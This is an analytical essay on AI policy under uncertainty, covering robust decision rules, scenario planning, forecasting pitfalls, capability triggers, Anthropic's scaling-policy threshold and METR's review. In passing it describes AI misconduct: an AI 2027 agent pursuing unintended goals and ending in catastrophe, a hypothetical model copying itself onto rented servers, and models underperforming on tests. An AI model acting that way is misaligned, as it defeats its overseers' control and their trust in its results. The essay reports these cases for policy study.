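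A lack of trusted probabilities matters less when one option is at least as good as the others in every future. In Lima, Kalra and colleagues compared five plans that fitted within 75 percent of the budget. One of them worked in every future in which any of the five did, so it was the most reliable however the futures were weighted. No policy in the AI table meets that standard. The capacity policy is best only under gradual progress, and anyone who recommends it should say that the recommendation holds for probabilities of fast progress between about 4 and 52 percent.

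### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad defend looking for a policy that is good enough across many futures, rather than one that is best across many, by comparing the choice to an election.

Suppose 100 advisers have probabilities of fast progress spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and each votes for the policy with the highest average payoff under their own probability. With the original table, capacity and restriction get 48 votes each and waiting gets four. The ministry then adds a slightly different version of the capacity policy, which pays 12, 28 and 11. This splits capacity's supporters, so restriction wins with 47 votes, against 33 for the new version and 16 for the old one.

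If each adviser instead approves every policy with an average payoff of at least zero, all 100 approve both versions of capacity, 63 approve restriction and 20 approve waiting. Splitting a policy into two versions no longer hurts it. This matters because officials can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

Adding an option can also change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose someone adds a total ban on training new AI models to the original table, with payoffs of 120, −60 and −80. The rule rejects the ban, whose largest regret is 120. But the ban's high payoff under fast progress raises capacity's largest regret from 50 to 110, while restriction's stays at 90, so the rule now selects restriction. An official who wanted restriction could therefore get it by proposing a ban that the rule would reject.

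For this reason Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard of what is good enough, although users of Robust Decision Making more often measure regret. Lempert and colleagues have defended regret by arguing that officials want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that regret is particularly unsuitable for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

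One weakness of a fixed standard is that it treats every failure alike. With a standard of zero, a payoff of −1 counts the same as a payoff of −100, even if −100 means a great many people die. A ministry could reduce this problem by using two standards, one for an acceptable result and a lower one for a disaster it wants to avoid in almost every scenario.

Settling for good enough also doesn't require the ministry to turn down something better. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that it could use the standard to narrow the choice and then discard any policy that another one beats in every respect. They are more troubled that their argument compares only two ways of voting. For example, advisers could instead rank all the policies, and the ministry could choose one that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. That method needs no standard of what is good enough, and Mogensen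 and Thorstad do not claim that theirs is better.

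## What do scenarios add, and how do they mislead?

Minimax regret and robust satisficing compare policies across a list of futures, so a future that nobody thinks to include can't affect the choice. Robust Decision Making generates the list by computer, while scenario planners write a few contrasting stories with enough detail to show how a plan would fare in each.

Scenario planning began with nuclear strategy. No general had fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power, and the strategist Herman Kahn thought that imagined wars could give planners "ersatz experience" of one, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). The oil company Shell later brought the method into business. By mid-1971 its planners had sent senior executives their first oil price scenarios, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). The head of planning hired Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor,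 to get the executives' attention, and Wack told them plausible stories about how the world around Shell might change. The oil crisis of 1973 made the method famous.

### Running a scenario exercise

Suppose a labour ministry is deciding whether to fund a ten-year programme that retrains call-centre workers as bookkeepers. Starting from that decision keeps the scenario exercise short, because the planners can ignore anything that wouldn't affect it, such as AI weapons.

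The planners then look for the uncertainties that matter most to the programme. Here these might be whether AI becomes reliable at keeping accounts and whether employers use it for that. The possible answers combine into four futures, and the planners write a page or two about each, describing who has lost work, what firms are hiring for and what voters are angry about.

Next the planners test the programme in each scenario. If AI stays bad at bookkeeping, the new bookkeepers find jobs. If AI becomes good at it and employers adopt it quickly, the ministry has moved people from one shrinking trade into another. If AI becomes good at it but employers adopt it slowly, the bookkeepers work for a few years and then need retraining again. The planners can therefore improve the programme without forecasting how good AI will be at bookkeeping. They might propose shorter courses in several trades,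 with a review every two years.

Finally, scenario planners list early signs of each future. These might include advertisements for junior bookkeepers starting to disappear, or insurers beginning to accept accounts that no person has checked.

### Two sets of AI futures

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios with two endings each, so that policymakers can test policies against them. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

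In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company tries one last, enormous training run. In one ending the new model disappoints, AI shares crash, and people keep using cheap and fairly modest AI tools, mostly to their benefit. In the other the run succeeds, and a rival soon publishes a comparable model for anyone to download. A group of researchers removes its built-in safeguards within weeks, and criminals use the altered model for hacking on a huge scale. An official who thinks slow progress would make rules for open models unnecessary could learn from the second ending that a single late breakthrough is enough to cause this kind of harm.

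The Centre for Future Generations chose its futures by listing 25 factors and keeping nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which allowed 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. They also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because they thought such futures unlikely. That is a sensible way to choose tests, but it means that powerful open models always lead to trouble in these scenarios. This pattern is therefore not evidence that they probably would in reality.

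The second set of scenarios addresses a narrower question, what AI will be able to do by 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths. It is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Path | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours | Detailed instructions, background and checking |
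| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Clear tasks and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a month | General direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | Collaboration where necessary |

The paper is meant to give governments a common starting point for policy, and the OECD says it also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The British government published five scenarios of its own in June 2026. Its science office, GO-Science, says in *AI Scenarios 2030* that it wants departments to use them as a shared baseline.

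For the fastest path, Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. AI 2027's superexponential curve used the same assumption, but its forecasters gave the curve a probability, while Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their paths. They interviewed nine technical experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly fell on the two middle paths, though all nine considered a wide range plausible. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four paths.

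That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in October 2025, when they stopped collecting it. In their slowest path, progress stalls after 2025, at roughly the abilities AI had then. AI has improved a good deal since, as Alpöge's use of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 showed. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level, so a ministry using the paper now should rewrite that path before testing anything against it.

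A minister given scenarios that range from AI stalling to AI surpassing people knows that a plan should cope with both, but not how much to spend on preparing for each.

### One story in detail

AI 2027 avoids this difficulty by mainly following one path. An American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI agents that do more and more of its research. By late 2027 the latest, Agent-4, has made that research 50 times faster, and staff have found signs that it is not pursuing the goals they tried to give it. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

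A single story has room to explain why people act as they do. Readers can see, for example, why sensible executives might keep using a system they distrust, which is hard to convey in a table of four paths.

The disadvantage of scenarios is that readers remember the story and forget the uncertainty around it. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader complained that Kokotajlo had told everyone there was a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, because the forecasters had always given a spread of dates. His own median had been 2028, and he recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. The reader replied that, for better or worse, 2027 had become the group's claim to fame. Kokotajlo was right about what the group had written, but when the title of a forecast is a year, many people will take that year as the forecast.

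### Scenario scrutiny

The same group, AI Futures Project, has since proposed using stories to test policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer must keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their own incentives. The writer should notice, for example, if a treaty works only because two rival governments never consider cheating.

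The post's clearest example of a failure is legal liability for AI companies. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was not careless, which gives it a reason to be careful. A supporter of such a law has to fit it into the AI 2027 scenario.

Congress passes the law in 2026, and it probably stops a few risky products from reaching the public. But in late 2027 OpenBrain is using Agent-4 inside the company, where it has no customers who could be injured. OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and let DeepCent take the lead. The law does little to change this choice, because a lawsuit comes after the harm. If Agent-4 causes a catastrophe, OpenBrain could not pay for the damage, and there might be no court left to order it to pay. So the supporter can't honestly write that OpenBrain stopped because of the law.

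The supporter of liability can reply that this scenario is the wrong one. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI products, the courts will still be working afterwards, and the threat of paying damages may well make companies more careful. AI Futures Project accepts this reply, and accepts that liability might be a useful part of a larger package. It then wants the supporter to describe a future in which the law matters and say how likely that future is.

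The law failed in one possible future, but it might work in others. An official who dropped liability because of this test would be relying on the forecast behind AI 2027. Passing the test also proves little, since almost any policy helps in some plausible future. The group compares the test to requiring builders to submit blueprints, which a client needs to see but which aren't enough to win the contract.

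The test can still be useful, as the group found when it tried it on its own plan. While writing a story in which America and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that neither country could check whether the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It went back and added an urgent programme to develop that technology, which also changed the group's real-world priorities.

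### How details mislead

A scenario with five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only about a 33 percent chance of coming true, because the probabilities multiply. A reader who finds every step believable may wrongly conclude that the whole scenario is likely.

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, but it often makes it feel more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) gives the example of a war between America and China. People may think a war that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war that starts for any reason, even though the second includes the first.

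Tetlock had already tested how scenario exercises affect experts' probabilities. Collins summarises the experiment, which comes from Tetlock's book on political forecasting, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years' experience. Tetlock asked some of them whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec might vote to leave. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100 percent, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into more specific stories, with different combinations of separatist election wins, referendum results, economic trouble and ill feeling, and asked for the probability of each. These added up to 158 percent on average.

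For example, suppose an expert gives Canada a 20 percent chance of breaking up and an 80 percent chance of surviving. The expert then imagines six ways it could break up, finds each fairly believable and gives each 10 percent. Break-up now has 60 percent and survival still has 80, for a total of 140. If the expert scales everything down to make the total 100, the chance of a break-up comes to 43 percent, more than double the original estimate, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

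The exercise most harmed the forecasts of people who were usually the most accurate. Tetlock called them "foxes", because they draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions, while "hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209 percent. Even after the foxes adjusted them to total 100 percent, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that Tetlock ran a similar exercise about the Japanese economy. According to Caplan, both exercises led experts to raise the probability of things that did not happen, and the forecasts of foxes who specialised in the subject worsened most.

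The impossible totals are stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 158 percent are a mistake whatever happened to Canada. The loss of accuracy depended on a close vote. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and if they had approved it, the experts who raised the chance of a break-up might have looked wise.

Scenario planners could fairly object that they aim to improve plans rather than probability estimates, and that an expert who overestimates the chance of a break-up might still write a better plan for one. Tetlock's experiment did not test that, but it does suggest that officials should not estimate probabilities right after a scenario workshop. Leaving probabilities out of the scenarios, as Hobbs and colleagues do, won't entirely solve the problem, because an official dividing a budget will still have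 to estimate some.

### Adding forecasts to the stories

One remedy is the kind of conditional forecast that Sarma and colleagues recommend. A ministry can ask forecasters for the probability of a serious AI accident by 2030 if parliament passes a licensing law, and the probability if it doesn't, instead of writing a story in which the law works. The difference between the two probabilities is closer to what the ministry needs to know.

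But the answers are easy to misread. Suppose the forecasters put the risk at 12 percent with the law and 8 percent without it. They may still think the law would make AI safer, because parliament is more likely to pass it after a near miss, which is also a sign that worse may follow. The ministry can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides the vote. It still can't check both answers, because parliament will either pass the law or not.

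Scoblic and Tetlock suggest another way to combine scenarios and forecasts. They think scenarios cover too much of the future to guide a decision, and forecasts too little. They would give each scenario a set of short-range forecasting questions whose answers help show whether the world is moving towards it.

Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". For the triumphant one, they suggest asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, and when China's international television network would overtake Voice of America in Africa. The questions must be so precise that someone who could see the future would be able to answer without asking what they meant. If forecasts for most of the cluster rise together, officials have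 a reason to adjust their strategy before any of the events has happened. (China's economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023.)

A ministry could do the same with the OECD's paths. It might ask whether METR will measure an 80 percent time horizon above 40 hours by the end of 2027, and whether driverless cars will provide 5 percent of American ride-hailing trips that year. If only the first probability rises, the world looks more like a variant of the "continues" path in which AI stays limited to digital work.

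The forecasters can be scored on such questions, which is a large improvement on a story about 2050. But somebody still has to judge what a 40-hour time horizon implies about 2030, let alone what an island implies about 2050, and nobody can score that judgment for years. Scoblic and Tetlock also acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away, so the questions have to be short-range and the ministry has to keep writing new ones.

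### Preparing for many crises

An official can also use scenarios without deciding which is likely. A flu pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue that governments should prepare functions that many different crises would require.

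Researchers collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To vary the scenarios, they used three yes-or-no questions for each type of crisis, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers. They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as shutting down a model already in use. For each capability, they asked whether it would help in a given scenario, whether the government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much each capability would help and how much harm it might do to others.

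Only 13 of the 65 actions have been rated so far, each by at most two people. Getting government institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of choosing priorities. The main exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, getting institutions to act together qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32 percent. Twelve of the 13 actions would need advance preparation.

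Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that governments decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether officials already have working contacts at AI companies and in allied governments. Both steps are cheap, so a ministry has little need for a pilot study to justify them. The ranking is much less reliable, as Mengesha and colleagues say, because they supplied the ratings themselves.

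The method also hides assumptions about probability, because it gives every scenario the same weight. Adding five more cyberattack scenarios would raise the priority of whatever helps against cyberattacks. American emergency planners once worked from 15 national scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism. The method can help a government decide what to have ready, but not when to pay for each item.

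### Do forecasts change strategy?

Better scenarios and forecasts will achieve little if nobody uses them. A month after AI 2027 appeared, Leicht argued in *Powerless Predictions* that forecasts rarely affect strategy, even among people who work on AI policy and take the forecasts seriously. Some people produce sophisticated forecasts and others draft and promote laws, but hardly anyone works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy.

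Leicht cites as evidence a series of defeats for advocates of AI safety rules. In 2023 they pushed for rules without anticipating how valuable AI would become to national economies or how closely their cause would become associated with one American party. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Advocates also backed laws that identified dangerous models by the computing power used in training, although that measure was becoming less precise. Leicht thinks this contributed to the governor's veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

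Leicht thinks AI laws pass mainly during short periods when an event has made politicians pay attention, and that an organisation can use such a period only if it has prepared for that kind of event. Leicht therefore wants each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. For example, a group that expects AI to disrupt jobs before it causes a disaster should build ties with trade unions now, so that people will believe it cares about workers when the layoffs come. If the disaster comes first, that group may become irrelevant, but another group will have prepared for the disaster.

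Betting on a particular future is close to the opposite of choosing a robust policy, though the two can be compatible. If a dozen organisations make different bets, the movement as a whole is prepared for several futures. A government can't rely on another government to make the opposite bet for it. The movement may also be less prepared than Leicht hopes, because its organisations share funders and read the same forecasts, and could easily all bet on the same future. Leicht mentions this risk but expects funding and private initiative to produce enough variety.

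A more serious difficulty is that the strategy requires an organisation to predict which event will alarm politicians and roughly when, and AI forecasters have been worst at predicting political reactions. Leicht replies that the forecasts only need to be better than those of rival lobbyists. That may be enough for an organisation that can accept having to close if it is wrong.

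## Can policy wait for warning signs?

A government can't bet on one future and close if it loses, as a lobbying group can, so it may prefer to act in stages, doing a little now and deciding in advance what would make it do more. Doctors often treat mildly raised blood pressure this way, without having to predict what it will be years later. They suggest less salt, ask the patient to take readings at home, agree on a reading above which the patient will start taking pills, and book another appointment in three months.

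Planners call this adaptive policy. Mengesha and colleagues call it "monitor-and-adapt", in contrast to predict-then-act, and report that American defence planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers use it. For AI, a ministry might open a testing laboratory now, track the longest tasks that AI systems can complete, and agree on the task length that would trigger emergency licensing. It would draft the licensing law before that point and review the arrangement every six months.

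The agreed length is a trigger, an observable event that officials have chosen in advance as the occasion to act or to review a policy. A trigger for action is like a smoke detector wired to the sprinklers, which work even if the guard is asleep but also soak the building when somebody burns the toast. If the detector instead rings a bell in the guard's office, as a trigger for review does, the guard can tell toast from a fire but may assume it's toast and not check.

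### How early must the trigger be?

Suppose licensing takes 18 months to set up, and the ministry believes that serious danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 1,000 hours. If the ministry waits until then to start, licensing will be in place 18 months late. The trigger for starting has to be lower, and how much lower depends on how far AI will advance during those 18 months.

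If the time horizon (the length of task that AI completes at a stated success rate) doubles every T months, then over a lead time of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

With a doubling time of four months, 18 months allows 4.5 doublings, or 23-fold growth, so the trigger must be at about 44 hours, roughly one working week. With a doubling time of seven months, growth is only sixfold, and the trigger can be as high as 168 hours, about a working month.

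The ministry needs a forecast to choose its trigger, even though it adopted the trigger to avoid relying on one. If it sets the trigger at 168 hours and the horizon then doubles every four months, AI will reach 1,000 hours about ten months later and the licences will come almost eight months too late. If it sets the trigger at 44 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, the licences will be ready more than a year early. The 1,000-hour threshold is also a forecast, and probably a worse one, because nobody has measured the task length at which danger starts.

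The forecast matters less when the response is quick, as the table shows.

| Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 354 hours | 552 hours |
| 18 months | 44 hours | 168 hours |
| 36 months | 2 hours | 28 hours |

Officials who disagree about the doubling time would set triggers that differ by a factor of about 1.6 if the lead time is six months, and by a factor of 14 if it is three years. AI has already passed the two-hour trigger. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours when OpenAI released it in August 2025, so a government that needs three years and expects the faster trend should have started then.

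Drafting the law and hiring the staff in advance is therefore worth more than it seems. It gets the response in place sooner and lets the ministry wait for better evidence before committing itself, much as the power company could after buying land and permits. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, by contrast, excludes emerging risks more than two years away, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If a response takes 18 months, this leaves only six months to notice the risk and decide what to do.

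Measurement takes time as well. If testers need three months to get a new model and publish its results, the real lead time is 21 months, and the triggers fall from 44 and 168 hours to 26 and 125 hours. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, so outside testers may start late.

The measurement may not be precise enough either. In early 2026 the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said with confidence whether it had passed a 44-hour trigger. An indicator can also stop being useful before AI reaches the trigger, as METR's time-horizon tasks nearly have. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a trial of how much AI speeds up programmers has become unreliable too, partly because many programmers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so it is hard to tell how long any one task took.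 METR also warns that capable models may perform below their ability on tests. A trigger that depends on one test should therefore come with a plan for replacing that test.

### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have used triggers for several years in what they call if-then commitments, under which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic sets out its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave people less time to notice and correct problems.

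*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and if the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

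Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) roughly calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster only partly speeds up the search for better methods. If labour and computing power matter about equally in that search, researchers must work four to nine times as fast (the squares of two and three). Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. The figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

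The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. The word "expect" addresses the lead-time problem. Researchers must build a model before anyone can test it, so test scores show how fast research was going some months ago. A company that waits for the scores to confirm the acceleration will find out late. In the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened.

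On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

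The threshold may have been crossed months before. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two but described a figure above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

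That disagreement is over the difference between 1.97 and two, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Still, almost four months passed between 15 July and 10 November. With a doubling time of four months, policymakers who started responding in November instead of July would face systems with nearly twice the time horizon.

### What METR could see

METR's independent assessment came out five days before Anthropic's announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

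The main published measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

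METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. This would still satisfy the policy, which requires only that AI be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. But the published evidence alone isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold, because the index is compatible with a speed-up well below twofold.

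The redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. Cotra notes that they cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they cover its analysis of what might slow progress down. They also cover forecasts of how future models will perform. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

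The reason Anthropic gives is fair, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would make the danger worse. But the threshold was met on the basis of a forecast that the public can't see. Anthropic does not name in its filing the future models it has in mind, or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Because the threshold depends on what a company "expects", a cautious company can act early, but a reluctant one could equally delay by saying that it doesn't expect a doubling yet, and outsiders would have little basis for disputing this. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, which would let officials check the forecast without giving it to rivals.

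Expectations can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. If Anthropic had shared those views, including the word "expect" would not have made the trigger apply any earlier.

### What happens when the threshold is met

In its policy, Anthropic says it plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models are pursuing the goals it intended. Its risk reports, which outsiders review, must describe progress on these plans.

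At least one part of the response was ready in time. Anthropic pays hundreds of outside participants for the weaknesses they find in its models' safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that would outperform their combined efforts. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic achieved this on 6 October, about three months ahead of its target date and a month before it declared the threshold met. The test covered safeguards against biological weapons. Other parts of the response may be less advanced, since Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

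None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Cotra is right that compounding acceleration would, on a simple extrapolation, lead to superintelligence within a year, then even a government that reacted to the November announcement at once would have less time than the 18 months in the earlier example. (Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

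### The trigger that Anthropic rewrote

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. In February 2026 it replaced this if-then promise to pause with more flexible responses. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

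In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text had warned that the company might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He grants that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. A commenter under the post recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic's employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it.

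The competitive argument has some force, because if one company pauses and three others carry on, the pause may prevent very little harm. But Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is only needed when a company has strong reasons not to pause. If the company can cancel the promise whenever those reasons arise, the trigger works more like an alert that leaves the company to decide than like an automatic pause.

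It is hard to know how much the change mattered. The old promise required a pause only if safeguards were missing, so even if Anthropic had not dropped it eight and a half months earlier, the company might have met the threshold in November and continued without pausing.

A trigger that a company can rewrite is still better than none. Anthropic publishes every version of the policy with the changes marked, including four further revisions between February and July, so outsiders can see what it promised and when it withdrew a promise. A government that relies on the policy should read each revision, and should not assume that any particular response will still be in place when the trigger is met. Writing the trigger into law would prevent the company from changing it, though a parliament still could.

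### Which signs for which policies?

Sarma and colleagues would match each trigger to the stage at which the harm occurs. Security policy should respond to demonstrated ability, so governments have to test models before release. For that they need staff who know what to look for and access to the companies' systems. The tests also have to be realistic. Whether a new hacking ability matters depends partly on whether it helps defenders as much as attackers.

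Labour policy can wait for observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages, if the benefit system and retraining programmes are ready beforehand and only the decision to spend is left. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that even this preparation would not be enough if AI quickly took over a broad range of office work, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of tripwires, indicators that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams, outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years and spread to consumers very fast, but none of these milestones alone led to a dramatic change in policy. They give several reasons: a threshold is hard to specify in advance, people dispute its significance when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would instead use indicators to structure regular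 assessments.

The history is weaker evidence against agreed triggers than it looks. No government had agreed to act if AI passed a bar exam, so their inaction shows only that impressive results alone aren't enough to make governments act. Anthropic's promise to pause is a better test because the company had agreed to it beforehand, and that example does support the doubts about agreed triggers.

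Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second warning sign would be difficult to use because officials would have to decide what counts as substantial, and only the AI companies can see how their research is done. Sarma and colleagues expect each company to be reluctant to publish figures on this automation alone, and suggest that companies agree on a common way of measuring it, perhaps with a government's help.

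Reviews also have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if important abilities could emerge in the late 2020s. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews, so it could go from 44 hours to about 350. Between quarterly reviews, it would grow by about 70 percent.

Officials are likely to accept a review trigger because it commits them to very little, but for the same reason it may achieve nothing. One compromise is to make the review compulsory and require the minister to justify not acting. When AI passes the 44-hour threshold, for example, the minister would have to start the licensing system within 60 days or explain to parliament why not. This leaves room for judgment if the measurement was wrong.

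### When one company crosses the line

Even a well-designed company trigger governs only that company's actions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. Mengesha and colleagues note that these differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* adds that the companies' policies contain no joint response. If one company discovers that a model is dangerous, its policy may prevent the model's release but does not settle what governments, cloud providers or rivals with similar models should do.

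Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's computers and onto rented servers. Someone has to detect it, an agency has to take charge, and someone needs the legal power to make the servers' owner shut the copy down. If nobody has settled these matters beforehand, the people involved will first discuss them during the emergency, without knowing what the others intend to do.

Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation harder. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players pay into a common fund, and everyone suffers a catastrophe if the fund is too small. When the players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Each player doubts that the others will pay enough, so paying seems pointless. AI companies are in a similar position if each one doubts that the others would pause. Anthropic gave that doubt as its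 reason for dropping its promise.

*The coordination gap* proposes a public registry to reduce these doubts. A public authority would write scenarios. Companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a dated plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to warn the government. Some of the plans could stay confidential.

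Other dangerous fields have parts of such a system. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard way of classifying nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident. But these arrangements developed over decades, often after disasters. AI incidents are also harder to classify, since one may begin as a cyberattack and end as a failure of safety controls in a biology laboratory.

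Nobody has tried the registry for AI, and companies have reasons to resist it. A precise trigger limits what their managers can do later, and one that goes off too often will lose credibility and create pressure to relax it. The proposal would give companies a financial reason to follow their plans. A company might, for example, deposit a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. This would work only if the company could not withdraw the promise and the bond together. The bond would also have to be large, because a company deciding whether to pause would weigh it against the value of staying ahead of its rivals.

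## How have earlier policies built on extrapolated trends turned out?

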